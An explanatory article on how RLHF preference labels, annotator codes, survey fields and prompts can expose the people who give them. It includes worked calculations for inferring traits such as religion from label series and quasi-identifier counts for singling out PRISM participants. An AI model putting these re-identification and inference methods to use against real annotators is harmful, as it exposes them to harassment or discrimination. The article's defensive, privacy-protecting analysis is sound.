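# Privacy risks of annotator data in RLHF: what preference labels reveal about the people who give them

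## What preference data records and what it could reveal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt (the question or instruction given to the model) and two candidate answers, then marks the one they prefer. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. The method suits qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as helpfulness, safety or tone. Developers can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the answer, but Liu, Shi and Sun regard human feedback as still necessary for subjective tasks (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

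An annotator is anyone who judges model answers for training or evaluation. Most annotators are crowd workers, according to Lodoen and Orchard's *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some ordinary ChatGPT users also see two answers and pick the one they prefer, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that these choices are used in training too.

An annotator's choices are also data about the annotator. A preference between two answers about abortion or immigration may reveal something about the annotator's politics or religion. This seems most likely with the subjective questions that still need human judges.

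### One judgement and its record

Suppose an annotator in Malta sits down one evening to compare answers. The record of one judgement might look like this (every entry is invented):

| Field | Entry | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator ID | A-0417 | A code that appears on all of this person's records |
| Time | 10 March 2026, 21:14 | Surrounding data |
| Prompt | Should shops in my town open on Sundays? | Text |
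| Answer 1 | A shared day of rest is worth protecting… | Text from a model |
| Answer 2 | Shopkeepers and customers should decide… | Text from a model |
| Choice | Answer 1 | The preference label |
| Reason | Families need one day together. | The annotator's own words |
| Survey | Age 55–64; Malta; religion: prefer not to say | Traits the annotator stated |

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which the annotator has chosen. The preference label is only the choice, a single bit that records answer 1 or answer 2. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the label contains neither the reason for the preference nor its strength. Annotators also have no way to mark whether their choice reflects personal taste or a view of the public good. Training files often have no separate field for the choice and instead list the prompt, the preferred answer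 and the rejected answer, so the order of the two answers is the label. According to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the sensitive information lies in that order.

Preference datasets vary considerably in what they record besides the label. LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 conversations from its website Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. Each conversation came with the vote, the full text, an anonymised user ID, a language tag and a timestamp. For OpenAI's CoVal dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. Participants also rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add criteria in their own words. PRISM, another public dataset, links people's judgements to their responses to a demographic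 survey, with a level of detail that *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes as rare.

As CoVal and PRISM show, researchers can derive preference pairs from rankings or numerical scores as well as from direct choices between two answers. A ranking of four answers without ties contains six pairs, so a CoVal participant who ranked 20 sets supplied up to 120 labels. These labels are not all independent, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Scores also record how far apart the annotator placed two answers, which a simple choice does not, so a finding about scores may not hold for preference labels.

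### From the label to the trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of training a language model on preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts. The researchers first trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as the annotators would. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model to get higher scores. A penalty in such training keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

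About 33,000 prompts went into training the reward model. The final step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors' rankings could influence that step only through the reward model's scores.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. To connect these numbers with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

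P(an annotator chooses A) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Equal scores give A a probability of 50%. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both does not change the probability.

Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each preference pair the developer computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

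loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

and averages it over the dataset. Take a pair in which the reward model puts A one point ahead. If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.31; if the annotator chose B, it is about 1.31. In the first case training widens the gap between the scores, and in the second it narrows the gap or reverses it. This is how one person's bit leaves a trace in a model. With tens of thousands of other labels pulling on the same parameters, the trace may be very faint.

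The basic formula has no term for the annotator, so it treats all annotators as if they shared one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues explain that this can bias the result when they do not. Several research groups have therefore added terms for an annotator's reliability or background, or built reward models for individuals and subgroups. Such models may serve people with minority tastes better, but they differ from the basic formula in privacy terms because they explicitly describe how a particular person or group chooses.

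Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces r with a measure of how much likelier an answer has become under the model in training than under a fixed reference copy. The labels therefore act directly on the final model, which *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) gives as the main intuition for why models trained with DPO should leak more about their preference data than models trained with PPO.

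### Five kinds of disclosure

"Leak" can mean several things. The invented record serves for an example of each.

- Re-identification means linking a record without a name to a particular person. Someone who knows a 60-year-old in Malta who compares chatbot answers in the evenings might recognise A-0417, and the ID would then lead to everything else that person labelled.
- Attribute inference means working out a trait that the record does not state. From A-0417's choices on Sunday trading, school prayer and divorce, an observer might guess that the annotator is a practising Catholic.
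- In membership inference, the observer asks whether a given record was in a model's training data at all. Having found the Sunday-trading question and its answers somewhere, the observer tests whether the developer trained on them. Feng and colleagues separate two targets here: a prompt with one of its answers, and the whole preference pair with its order.
- Recovery of a single label starts from more knowledge. The observer already has the prompt and both answers and wants only the missing bit, which is whether A-0417 chose answer 1.
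- Property inference concerns the group and not any one member, for instance the share of annotators who live in Malta. Some such facts are already public: Lodoen and Orchard report that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers.

An observer who succeeds at one of these does not automatically succeed at the others. Someone who recovers a label from a trained model learns only that somebody preferred answer 1. To harm A-0417 with that label, the observer must also know whose it was, and probably needs more labels from the same person. Membership inference alone often reveals little, because the prompts in many datasets are public. It would matter more if taking part revealed something about a person, as in a project that recruited only patients of one clinic.

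### Traits in the label and traits in the text

The survey field in the example states an age and a country. A prompt can also disclose personal details, for example if it begins "As a Catholic shopkeeper…". These disclosures don't depend on the choice, so hiding the choice would not remove them. An experiment on what labels reveal has to separate what the choice reveals from what the survey fields and prompts state, or it will attribute to the label information that was already in the text.

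Text can reveal personal traits without stating them. For *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), three people read social posts that contained no explicit demographic label and judged which traits a reader could infer. In the 120 posts that had passed an automatic filter, the majority found gender inferable in 18.3%, marital status also in 18.3%, and political orientation almost never. They judged only whether an inference seemed possible, and their judgements were not checked against the posters' actual traits. The results still show that deleting survey answers and explicit statements such as "as a Catholic" does not remove every clue to a person's traits.

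The privacy risk also depends on who wrote the text. In Chatbot Arena the voter writes the prompt, so the prompt and the vote can both reveal information about the same person. Most InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of them so that the models would not learn sensitive customer details. This filtering did not hide the rankings made by the contractors, who had also written some of the early prompts.

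Much of the work on protecting annotators assumes that only the label is secret, while the prompt and answers are public. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, justify this by noting that prompts usually come from existing datasets. The assumption suits a public Reddit post with two machine-written summaries better than prompts that resemble real conversations about health, law or money. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) raises this concern about a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Jiang and colleagues concede that protecting the label alone is not enough in such cases.

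### Who might look, and what an annotator could lose

Chowdhury and colleagues warn that an attack at any stage of the pipeline might expose annotators. What an attacker could do depends heavily on the stage.

The contractor or laboratory that collects the judgements is best placed to infer annotators' traits. A firm that pays annotators usually knows who they are, so an employee or a thief with access to its files could infer their traits without first having to re-identify them. Chowdhury and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In the central one, the laboratory holds the true labels and promises that what it later publishes will reveal little about them. In the local one, each annotator's label passes through a randomising step before the laboratory sees it, which protects the annotator from the laboratory as well.

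Anyone who downloads a released dataset sees only the fields the publisher left in, but can study them for as long as they like and match them against other sources. If the release keeps a stable ID for each annotator, the downloader can also look at all of one person's choices together. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a study that trained models to imitate how individual annotators explain their labels, notes that repeated behaviour may reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns, and asks that nobody use such models to infer private attributes.

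The third observer has only a trained model, not the records. An ordinary user can send it prompts and read the replies. Someone with the model's files can do more, such as compute the exact probability it assigns to each of two answers. Jiang and colleagues design their protection against a stronger opponent, who sees the trained model and the intermediate versions saved during training, knows the prompt and both answers, and wants to learn which answer one person chose. Planning for this opponent is sensible because a defence that holds against it also holds against weaker ones. Most people with access to a chatbot could not do as much.

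Jiang and colleagues suggest that choices on politically charged or ethically sensitive prompts may expose an annotator's stance, beliefs or group membership, and that harassment and employment discrimination could result. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of investment advisers who judge AI-written recommendations, and whose labels could reveal their strategies, risk appetite and financial objectives. This inference is more direct than the political one, because the choice is itself the professional judgement that the adviser sells.

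An observer could also be wrong about an annotator and act on the mistake, and the annotator could lose work as a result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotation responses are not settled opinions, and that people often construct an answer on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those were verdicts on harm, not choices between two answers, but the same doubt applies to guessing an annotator's religion from their choice between two answers about Sunday trading.

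The harassment, the discrimination and the exposed investment strategy are all hypothetical. Chowdhury and colleagues write that several privacy breaches, some affecting human labelers, had been reported since ChatGPT appeared. They cite another paper for this, but describe no incident in which someone used a preference label against the person who gave it.

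## How much a series of choices can say about a person: a calculation

A single choice between two answers is weak evidence about the person who made it. Catholics disagree among themselves about whether shops should open on Sunday, for example, and so do atheists. But weak evidence adds up over many choices, and elementary statistics can show how quickly.

The groups and rates in this example are invented. Suppose half of annotators belong to group F and half to group C, and on every question they choose between a formal answer and a casual one. Members of F choose the formal answer 60% of the time, and members of C choose it 40% of the time. An observer has a series of labels from one annotator and wants to know which group that person belongs to.

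### Adding up the evidence

Before seeing any labels, the observer's odds are even. A formal choice is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from a member of F as from a member of C, so it multiplies the odds in favour of F by 1.5. A casual choice divides them by 1.5. After one label, the observer's best guess is right 60% of the time.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A formal choice adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the running total, and a casual choice subtracts the same amount. Statisticians call this total the log-likelihood ratio. Since a member of F makes the formal choice 60% of the time, each of their labels adds on average

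0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 ≈ 0.081

Odds of 19 to 1, which amount to 95% confidence, require a total of ln 19, or about 2.944. Dividing 2.944 by 0.081 gives about 36 labels. More generally, if F chooses the formal answer at rate p and C at rate q, the average gain per label is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| Rate in F | Rate in C | Average gain per label | Labels for 19 to 1, equal groups | Labels if F is 5% of annotators |
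|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.0811 | 36 | 73 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.0201 | 147 | 293 |
| 52% | 48% | 0.0032 | 920 | 1,839 |

Halving the gap between the two groups' rates roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Identifying a member of a rare group takes about twice as many labels as identifying a member of a common one, because the observer starts with odds of 19 to 1 against membership. At rates of 60% and 40%, the first 36 labels only bring those odds to even.

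Some annotators produce this many labels. CoVal participants could give up to 120, and if InstructGPT's contractors split the ranking equally, each ranked answers to about 800 prompts.

The figure of 36 labels is an average, and individuals vary widely around it. *Using evidence to make decisions* (Jenkins, 2020) recounts an unpublished wartime result of Alan Turing's that if the log-likelihood ratio follows a bell curve, its variance is twice its mean. A mean of 2.9 then gives a standard deviation of about 2.4. After 36 labels, the odds for around two-thirds of F's members would be between 2 to 1 and 200 to 1. An observer who guessed each annotator's group from the style they chose more often would be right about 89% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 65 labels.

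### When members of a group differ

So far every member of F has had the same rate, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 55% and 45% are group averages, and that individual rates vary around them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The groups then overlap heavily, with about two-thirds of F's members having rates between 45% and 65% and about two-thirds of C's between 35% and 55%.

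An observer with unlimited labels would know each annotator's personal rate exactly. The best rule would then be to guess F for anyone above 50% and C for anyone below. But 31% of F's members have rates below 50%, and 31% of C's members have rates above it, so the rule would be right for only about 69% of people.

*It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002), a guide to comparing groups, gives the same figure. The effect size is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, here 10/10 = 1. In Coe's table, which also assumes bell curves, an effect size of 1 corresponds to a 0.69 chance of correctly guessing a person's group from their score.

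The next table shows how often the observer guesses correctly at average rates of 55% and 45%, with and without this variation.

| Labels per person | Members of a group all alike | Members vary by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 73% | 65% |
| 147 | 89% | 68% |
| 920 | 99.9% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% |

When members of a group are alike, additional labels keep helping the observer. When they vary, the observer has nearly reached the limit by 147 labels, and the next 773 add about one percentage point. The limit therefore matters more than the number of labels. A company can get more labels by employing the same annotator for another month, but the extra labels only measure that person's rate more precisely and cannot distinguish a member of F from a member of C who has the same rate.

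Extra labels can even make the estimate worse if the observer ignores the variation in personal rates. For an annotator whose true rate of choosing the formal answer is 55%, the simple calculation typically gives odds of about 100 million to 1 after 920 labels that the annotator belongs to F. The correct odds are about 1.6 to 1, because 38% of the people with that rate belong to C. The correct odds reach 19 to 1 only for annotators with a personal rate of at least 79%, which fewer than one in a hundred members of F have. If F made up only 5% of annotators, the required rate would be above 100%, so the observer could never be that sure that anyone belongs to F.

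The ceiling is higher when the effect size is larger. With the same 10-point variation, average rates of 52% and 48% give a ceiling of 58%, while 60% and 40% give 84%. An observer can also combine several habits. Suppose the groups differ in how they choose on formality, religion, family and politics, each with an effect size of 1. If these four habits are unrelated within each group, their combined effect size is 2, and the ceiling is again 84%. A varied set of questions may therefore reveal more about an annotator than a long series of similar ones.

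*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) offers indirect evidence, from ratings of toxic comments, of how much real annotators vary within a group. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. The researchers trained models to predict the individual ratings of 5,002 annotators, who had given about 22 each. Adding the annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions. Neither the models with this information nor those without it differed significantly from models given shuffled group assignments.

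That result is consistent with large differences between individuals, but it doesn't measure them. The models had already learned from each annotator's own ratings, so information about the annotator's group may have added little. The experiment also worked in the opposite direction, predicting labels from groups, and used ratings of single comments instead of preference pairs.

### What the calculation takes for granted

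The observer needs to know which labels came from the same person. With only one label per person, at rates of 60% and 40%, nobody can guess a person's group better than 60% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that single anonymous labels also can't distinguish between three explanations for an even split on a question. Each annotator may be equally likely to pick either answer, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the form forces them to pick.

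Asking the same annotator the same question twice reveals lasting differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues show that two different annotators disagree more often than one annotator disagrees with themselves, and that the gap between the two rates is exactly half the variance of these lasting differences. With firm camps, different annotators disagree 50% of the time and the same annotator never does. In the 60/40 example, the rates are 50% and 48%, so one repeated question reveals very little.

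Developers have reasons to keep the link between labels and the people who gave them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that developers cannot learn the average reward across different types of user from anonymous labels. They regard this average as the natural target when one model serves everybody. If each label is paired with just one other from the same user, developers can make an approximate correction to DPO, but an observer can also start to build a profile of that user.

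Removing the link protects individuals better than it protects groups. Suppose group F favours the formal answer 60% of the time and the other group favours it 40% of the time. If 52% of a large set of unlinked labels favour the formal answer, then 60% of the labels came from group F. This kind of calculation is called property inference, and it can be done without annotator IDs.

The observer also needs to know the group rates, perhaps from another dataset that includes a survey. A wrong estimate can make the observer too confident. If the observer assumes 60% and 40% when the truth is 55% and 45%, they will typically calculate odds of 19 to 1 after about 73 labels, when the correct odds are about 4 to 1. An observer who swaps the two groups' rates will become more certain of the wrong answer as labels accumulate.

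Finally, the calculation treats every label as a separate piece of evidence with the same value, but this is not true of labels derived from a single ranking. In the extreme case, where 36 labels are six choices copied six times each, the average odds are about 1.6 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Labels are also not independent when people within a group differ, because a person with an unusual taste applies it to every question.

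Questions also differ in how sharply they divide the groups. If only one question in ten splits F and C 60% to 40%, and the rest do not separate them at all, the observer needs about 360 labels instead of 36. If every question splits them 80% to 20%, four labels are enough on average. Someone who can choose the questions, such as the company collecting the judgements, could therefore infer an annotator's group from far fewer labels than someone who downloads the released data.

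### Similar tastes as directions in space

An observer who does not know in advance that formality is the habit to count can still look for patterns geometrically, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A real embedding may have about a thousand numbers, but this example uses only two, the first for formality and the second for length.

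Suppose the formal answer is at (0.9, 0.4) and the casual one at (0.1, 0.5). Subtracting the rejected answer from the chosen one gives an arrow, which is (0.8, −0.1) for someone who chose the formal answer and (−0.8, 0.1) for someone who chose the casual one. Both arrows lie along the same line, which is set by the two texts, so the label determines only which way the arrow points.

A linear reward gives each annotator a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and scores an answer by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. An annotator with weights (2, 0) cares only about formality. They score the formal answer 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points higher, so under the Bradley–Terry model they choose it 83% of the time. An annotator with weights (−2, 0) chooses the casual answer 83% of the time. Over many pairs, annotators with similar weights tend to produce arrows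 that point in similar directions. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) uses this to sort preference pairs into clusters, as one step in producing artificial preference data.

They also tested whether the clusters matched groups of annotators. Their real datasets did not record annotators' groups, so they used GPT-4 to simulate two. For each prompt, the model wrote one answer for an elementary school pupil and another that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each pair also had a simulated choice and annotator type. One resulting cluster was 95.6% PhD-student preferences and the other was 93.1% school-pupil preferences.

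These figures probably reflect how sharply the simulated groups differed more than how real annotators behave. In the 60/40 example, all the arrows from formal choices would also gather on one side, but only 60% of them would come from members of F. The arrows would form the same two clusters even if every annotator chose by tossing a coin. A cluster of pairs is evidence about people only if the observer can see that one person's arrows keep falling on the same side. Even a real cluster of people has no label, so someone would still have to find out whether its members share a religion, an age or only a preference for long words.

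### Taste and fingerprint

All of this concerns taste, which many people share and which might place a person in a group. A fingerprint, by contrast, is a pattern that singles out one record. The list of items a person judged may be enough to form one, regardless of their choices.

In a hypothetical dataset, 1,000 annotators each judge 100 prompts drawn at random from 10,000. An observer learns that a particular person judged two of those prompts, perhaps because the person complained about them on a forum. The chance that any other given annotator received both is about 1 in 10,000, so usually none of the other 999 did, and the observer can find the person's record without looking at any of the choices. If all 1,000 annotators had judged the same 100 prompts, knowing which prompts the person judged would not have helped the observer.

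Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, demonstrated the danger using film ratings from about 480,000 Netflix subscribers. Their method gives more weight to films that few people rated, because a rare film narrows the search more than a popular one. Eight dated ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. The attack used the scores and dates as well as the list of films, but Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that just knowing someone rated a film is informative.

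Netflix subscribers chose their own films, so the list of films also reflected their interests. Paid annotators usually judge whatever prompts they receive, and a randomly assigned list of prompts can identify them without revealing anything about their tastes. Their choices can also identify them, since 20 choices between two responses allow more than a million patterns, but only to an observer who already knows how they chose.

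The two risks also need different protections. Flipping some labels at random moves both groups' rates towards 50%, so an observer needs more labels to infer a trait, but it doesn't change the list of prompts.

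## What published datasets disclose and what removing identifiers achieves

How much an observer can learn about an annotator depends on what the publisher releases besides the labels. Some developers have published only totals for their annotators as a group. Others have released every judgement with a code for the person who made it, and in one case a detailed personal profile as well.

### A profile for every participant

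*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with detailed profiles of its participants. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. All of them filled in a survey, and 1,396 then talked with language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values or controversial subjects, so the files contain people's views on abortion, religion and immigration, as well as disputes at work and intimate relationships.

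Each participant has a code that appears on their survey answers and all their conversations. The survey asks about age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence, always with the option "Prefer not to say". Participants also describe their values and beliefs in their own words, using 44 words on average. The conversation file also records when each conversation ended, to the second.

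PRISM's scores convert to roughly 45 preference pairs per participant, counting ties. Each opening prompt received up to four answers, which gives up to six pairs, and each later prompt received two answers, which gives one pair. The total is more than the 36 labels in the earlier 60/40 example, though again not all of the pairs are independent.

The PRISM survey usually records a participant's religion, so nobody needs those pairs to infer it. The pairs might help an observer infer a participant's politics, which the survey does not cover. They could also supply the group rates an observer would need to infer traits in a dataset without a demographic survey, such as Chatbot Arena's.

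Kirk and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the data would become public, and that demographic details and written answers could identify them. The terms of use forbid trying to re-identify anyone or combining the data with other sources to infer sensitive information. The researchers also used software to search the 38,183 passages that participants wrote for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 passages, and the researchers read these and found no personal information. They did not check the other passages by hand, and software of this kind would miss a sentence such as "I'm the only vet on the island".

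The terms may deter researchers with a reputation to protect, but they probably won't stop someone who wants to harass a participant. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participants could still be re-identified.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a newer dataset with a median of 26 conversations per annotator, against 6 in PRISM. The paper presents this as useful for building personalised models, but having more conversations from each annotator also helps an observer learn about that person. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and the language of a prompt is a clue to where the annotator lives.

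At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the Community Alignment dataset. This overlap makes it harder to find someone by the prompts they judged, but it also lets an observer compare people's choices on the same prompt and spot unusual ones.

### Totals for small groups

Kirk and colleagues name missing annotator IDs and missing demographic details among the gaps in earlier preference datasets. For several well-known projects, they could compare their participants only with totals for the whole group:

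| Project | People with published traits | Where they live | Form of the traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless answers) | 28 | All in the US | Group totals |
| Anthropic's red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful answers) | 115 of 324 | All in the US | Group totals |
| OpenAI's summarisation comparisons | 21 | 60% in the US | Group totals |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT | 19 of 40 | 44% in the Philippines or Bangladesh | Group totals |
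| PRISM | 1,500 | 26% in the US, 23% in the UK | A profile of each person |

In the survey in the InstructGPT row, Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals each made up 22% of respondents, and fewer than half of the contractors responded. These results qualify Lodoen and Orchard's claim that the two groups made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers.

Group totals reveal much less than individual profiles because they do not show which traits belong to the same person. A reader told that 7% of a group is aged 18 to 24 and 11% has a graduate-level degree cannot tell whether anyone fits both descriptions. In a small group, however, a percentage can represent one person. Each HH-RLHF annotator in the table makes up 3.6% of the total, and the published traits include sexual orientation. Seven countries had one InstructGPT respondent each. A stranger could do little with these figures, but a colleague who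 already knows most of the group might work out who the remaining person is.

### How a few facts narrow the field

PRISM's survey answers don't include names, but several answers together may fit only one participant. Such answers are called quasi-identifiers. An acquaintance might easily know someone's approximate age, country, religion and marital status, and could use these to search for that person's profile.

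The published totals show roughly how much these details narrow down who a participant could be. Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, 197 are aged 55 to 64, 487 are Christian, 12 are Buddhist, 463 are married, 340 live in the UK and 77 live in New Zealand. The next table estimates how many participants would match each of three imaginary people by multiplying 1,500 by the share of participants with each of that person's traits.

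| Known so far | UK, Christian | New Zealand, Christian | UK, Buddhist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Aged 55–64 | 197 | 197 | 197 |
| Country of residence | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Religion | 14 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Married | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An expected count of 0.1 means that PRISM probably has no such participant. But if the observer already knows that a married Buddhist of that age in the UK took part, the chance that nobody else matches is about 90%. That chance is about 36% for the Christian in New Zealand and 1% for the Christian in the UK. Knowing the person's gender would roughly halve all three expected counts.

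The calculation unrealistically assumes that the traits are unrelated. People aged 55 to 64 are probably married more often than participants as a whole, so the real number of matches may be higher. The real number would probably be lower for a combination such as widowed and under 25. Someone with the file can count the matching records instead of estimating. More generally, six age bands, 38 countries of residence, 11 religious categories and four marital statuses allow about 10,000 combinations for only 1,500 people.

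It is harder to learn whether a particular person took part, but recruitment figures can help here too. Kirk and colleagues report that Prolific had 389 workers in New Zealand who were born there and spoke fluent English, and 77 people in New Zealand took part. Someone known to belong to that pool therefore has about a one in five chance of being in PRISM, compared with about one in a hundred for the corresponding US pool.

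### When the worker's code leads to a name

Sometimes an observer can identify an annotator from their code alone, without any quasi-identifiers. This happened on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The site had about 500,000 workers in 2013, according to UT Austin's *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). It paid them without workers and employers learning each other's identities, so many researchers regarded the workers as anonymous.

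In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013), Lease and colleagues showed that a feature of the site's design exposed information about many workers, in some cases including their identities. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* explains that Amazon used the same ID for a person's work on Mechanical Turk and their activity elsewhere on its sites, such as product reviews. Anyone who had the worker ID from a research file could look for the matching public profile. In *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, the blogger psadil recounts one demonstration in which a web search for an ID brought up the worker's photograph and full name. When psadil searched for their own ID, nothing came up.

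The failure came from publishing a code that was also in use elsewhere, not from what the workers judged or how they judged it. A publisher can prevent it by giving each worker a new code. CloudResearch, which sells tools for online studies, built one that does this automatically. PRISM also replaces Prolific's codes with its own.

The safest procedure is to draw each new code at random, store the list matching worker IDs to codes separately, and draw new codes for every release. A code calculated from the worker ID by a known formula offers little protection, because anyone with a list of worker IDs could apply the formula to each one and look for the results in the file.

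New codes stop an observer from matching two releases by ID, but if both contain the same conversations, the observer can still match them by prompt text or end time. PRISM's 27,172 prompts contain 26,673 different texts, so almost any prompt is enough to find the same conversation in another copy of the data. The 8,011 conversations have 7,820 different end times, so end times would work nearly as well.

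### Coarser categories and k-anonymity

The publisher can make quasi-identifiers less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with an age band, or a country with a region. If some combinations are still rare, the publisher can delete the rare values or the whole record.

The usual target is k-anonymity. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. With k = 5, an observer who knows all of someone's quasi-identifiers finds at least four other people who match equally well.

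PRISM does not meet k-anonymity even for k = 2 if country of birth counts as a quasi-identifier. In the published breakdown, 23 countries of birth have only one participant each. To reach k = 5 on this detail alone, the publisher would have to merge or delete every country with fewer than five participants. That would affect only 63 people, about 4% of participants, but it would remove half the countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited widely to include people whom earlier datasets had left out, and these people's details would be the first to be merged or deleted.

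Merging categories also gives only limited protection. For the married Christian in New Zealand, the expected number of matches was 1.0. Combining New Zealand with Australia, and the age band 55–64 with everyone older, raises it to about 3. Leaving out marital status as well raises it to about 10, but these changes make the data much less useful for comparing older and younger New Zealanders.

A broad category also hides little when nearly everyone in it belongs to the same narrower one. In PRISM's regional groups, 94% of the participants from the Middle East are from Israel, and everyone from Northern America outside the US is Canadian, so replacing the country with the region would hide almost nothing about these people. PRISM also publishes participants' own descriptions of their religion and ethnicity alongside the broader categories. There are 137 different descriptions of religion and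 264 of ethnicity, and an unusual one could identify someone whom the category "Other" would have hidden.

Even a file that meets the standard can reveal a trait. Suppose five annotators share the same age band, region and religion, and all five consistently chose answers in favour of stricter immigration rules. Someone who knows that a friend is one of the five learns how the friend chose, without finding out which record is the friend's.

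The guarantee also weakens when one person appears in several releases. One file might list an annotator as aged 55–64 and living in Oceania, while another lists the same annotator as aged 60–69 and living in New Zealand. Someone who can match the two records knows that the person is aged 60–64 and lives in New Zealand. The combined data may therefore not be 5-anonymous even if each file is.

k-anonymity protects only against an observer who identifies people by the fields the publisher lists as quasi-identifiers, and choosing those fields is the hardest part of applying it to preference data. An observer might also know which prompts a person judged or how the person chose, and either can single out a record, as film ratings did for Netflix subscribers. Making the labels 5-anonymous would require each annotator to share identical choices on identical prompts with at least four others. Few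 datasets meet that requirement, and forcing them to would remove most of the disagreement that makes the data worth collecting. k-anonymity therefore suits the survey fields much better than the labels.

### Removing text and breaking the link

Free text is hard to make less specific, so the simplest protection is to delete it. A publisher can leave out self-descriptions and written feedback and still release the preference labels. In PRISM, this would remove 1,500 descriptions of people's values and 8,011 comments on conversations. Researchers would lose the participants' own explanations of what they wanted from a model.

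The prompts are harder to remove, because a preference between two answers means little without the prompt. In PRISM, the participants wrote the prompts themselves. A publisher could rewrite the prompts to remove personal details, but would have to rewrite the answers too, because they often repeat details from the prompts.

Even a prompt without personal details may offer a clue about its writer. Kirk and colleagues tested whether participants' traits predicted the topics they raised, controlling for the type of conversation they had been asked to have. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more often about elections and travel, and people in the US asked more often about abortion than people elsewhere. These clues seem weak, because when the researchers grouped prompts with similar wording,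 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random selection would be.

A single weak clue rarely identifies anyone, but a persistent investigator could combine several, such as a profession from one prompt and a home region from another, and search the web for people who fit. This used to take a lot of patience. Language-model agents that can read the conversations and search the web could do much of the work, so publishers probably should not rely on the difficulty of the search to protect annotators.

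The most thorough way to remove identifiers is to release each judgement as a separate record, without an annotator code or an exact time, and to shuffle the order. An observer can then no longer group one person's choices, which the earlier calculations used to infer traits. Recognisable prompts can still link some records. If two questions mention the same rare illness, a reader may guess that the same person wrote both.

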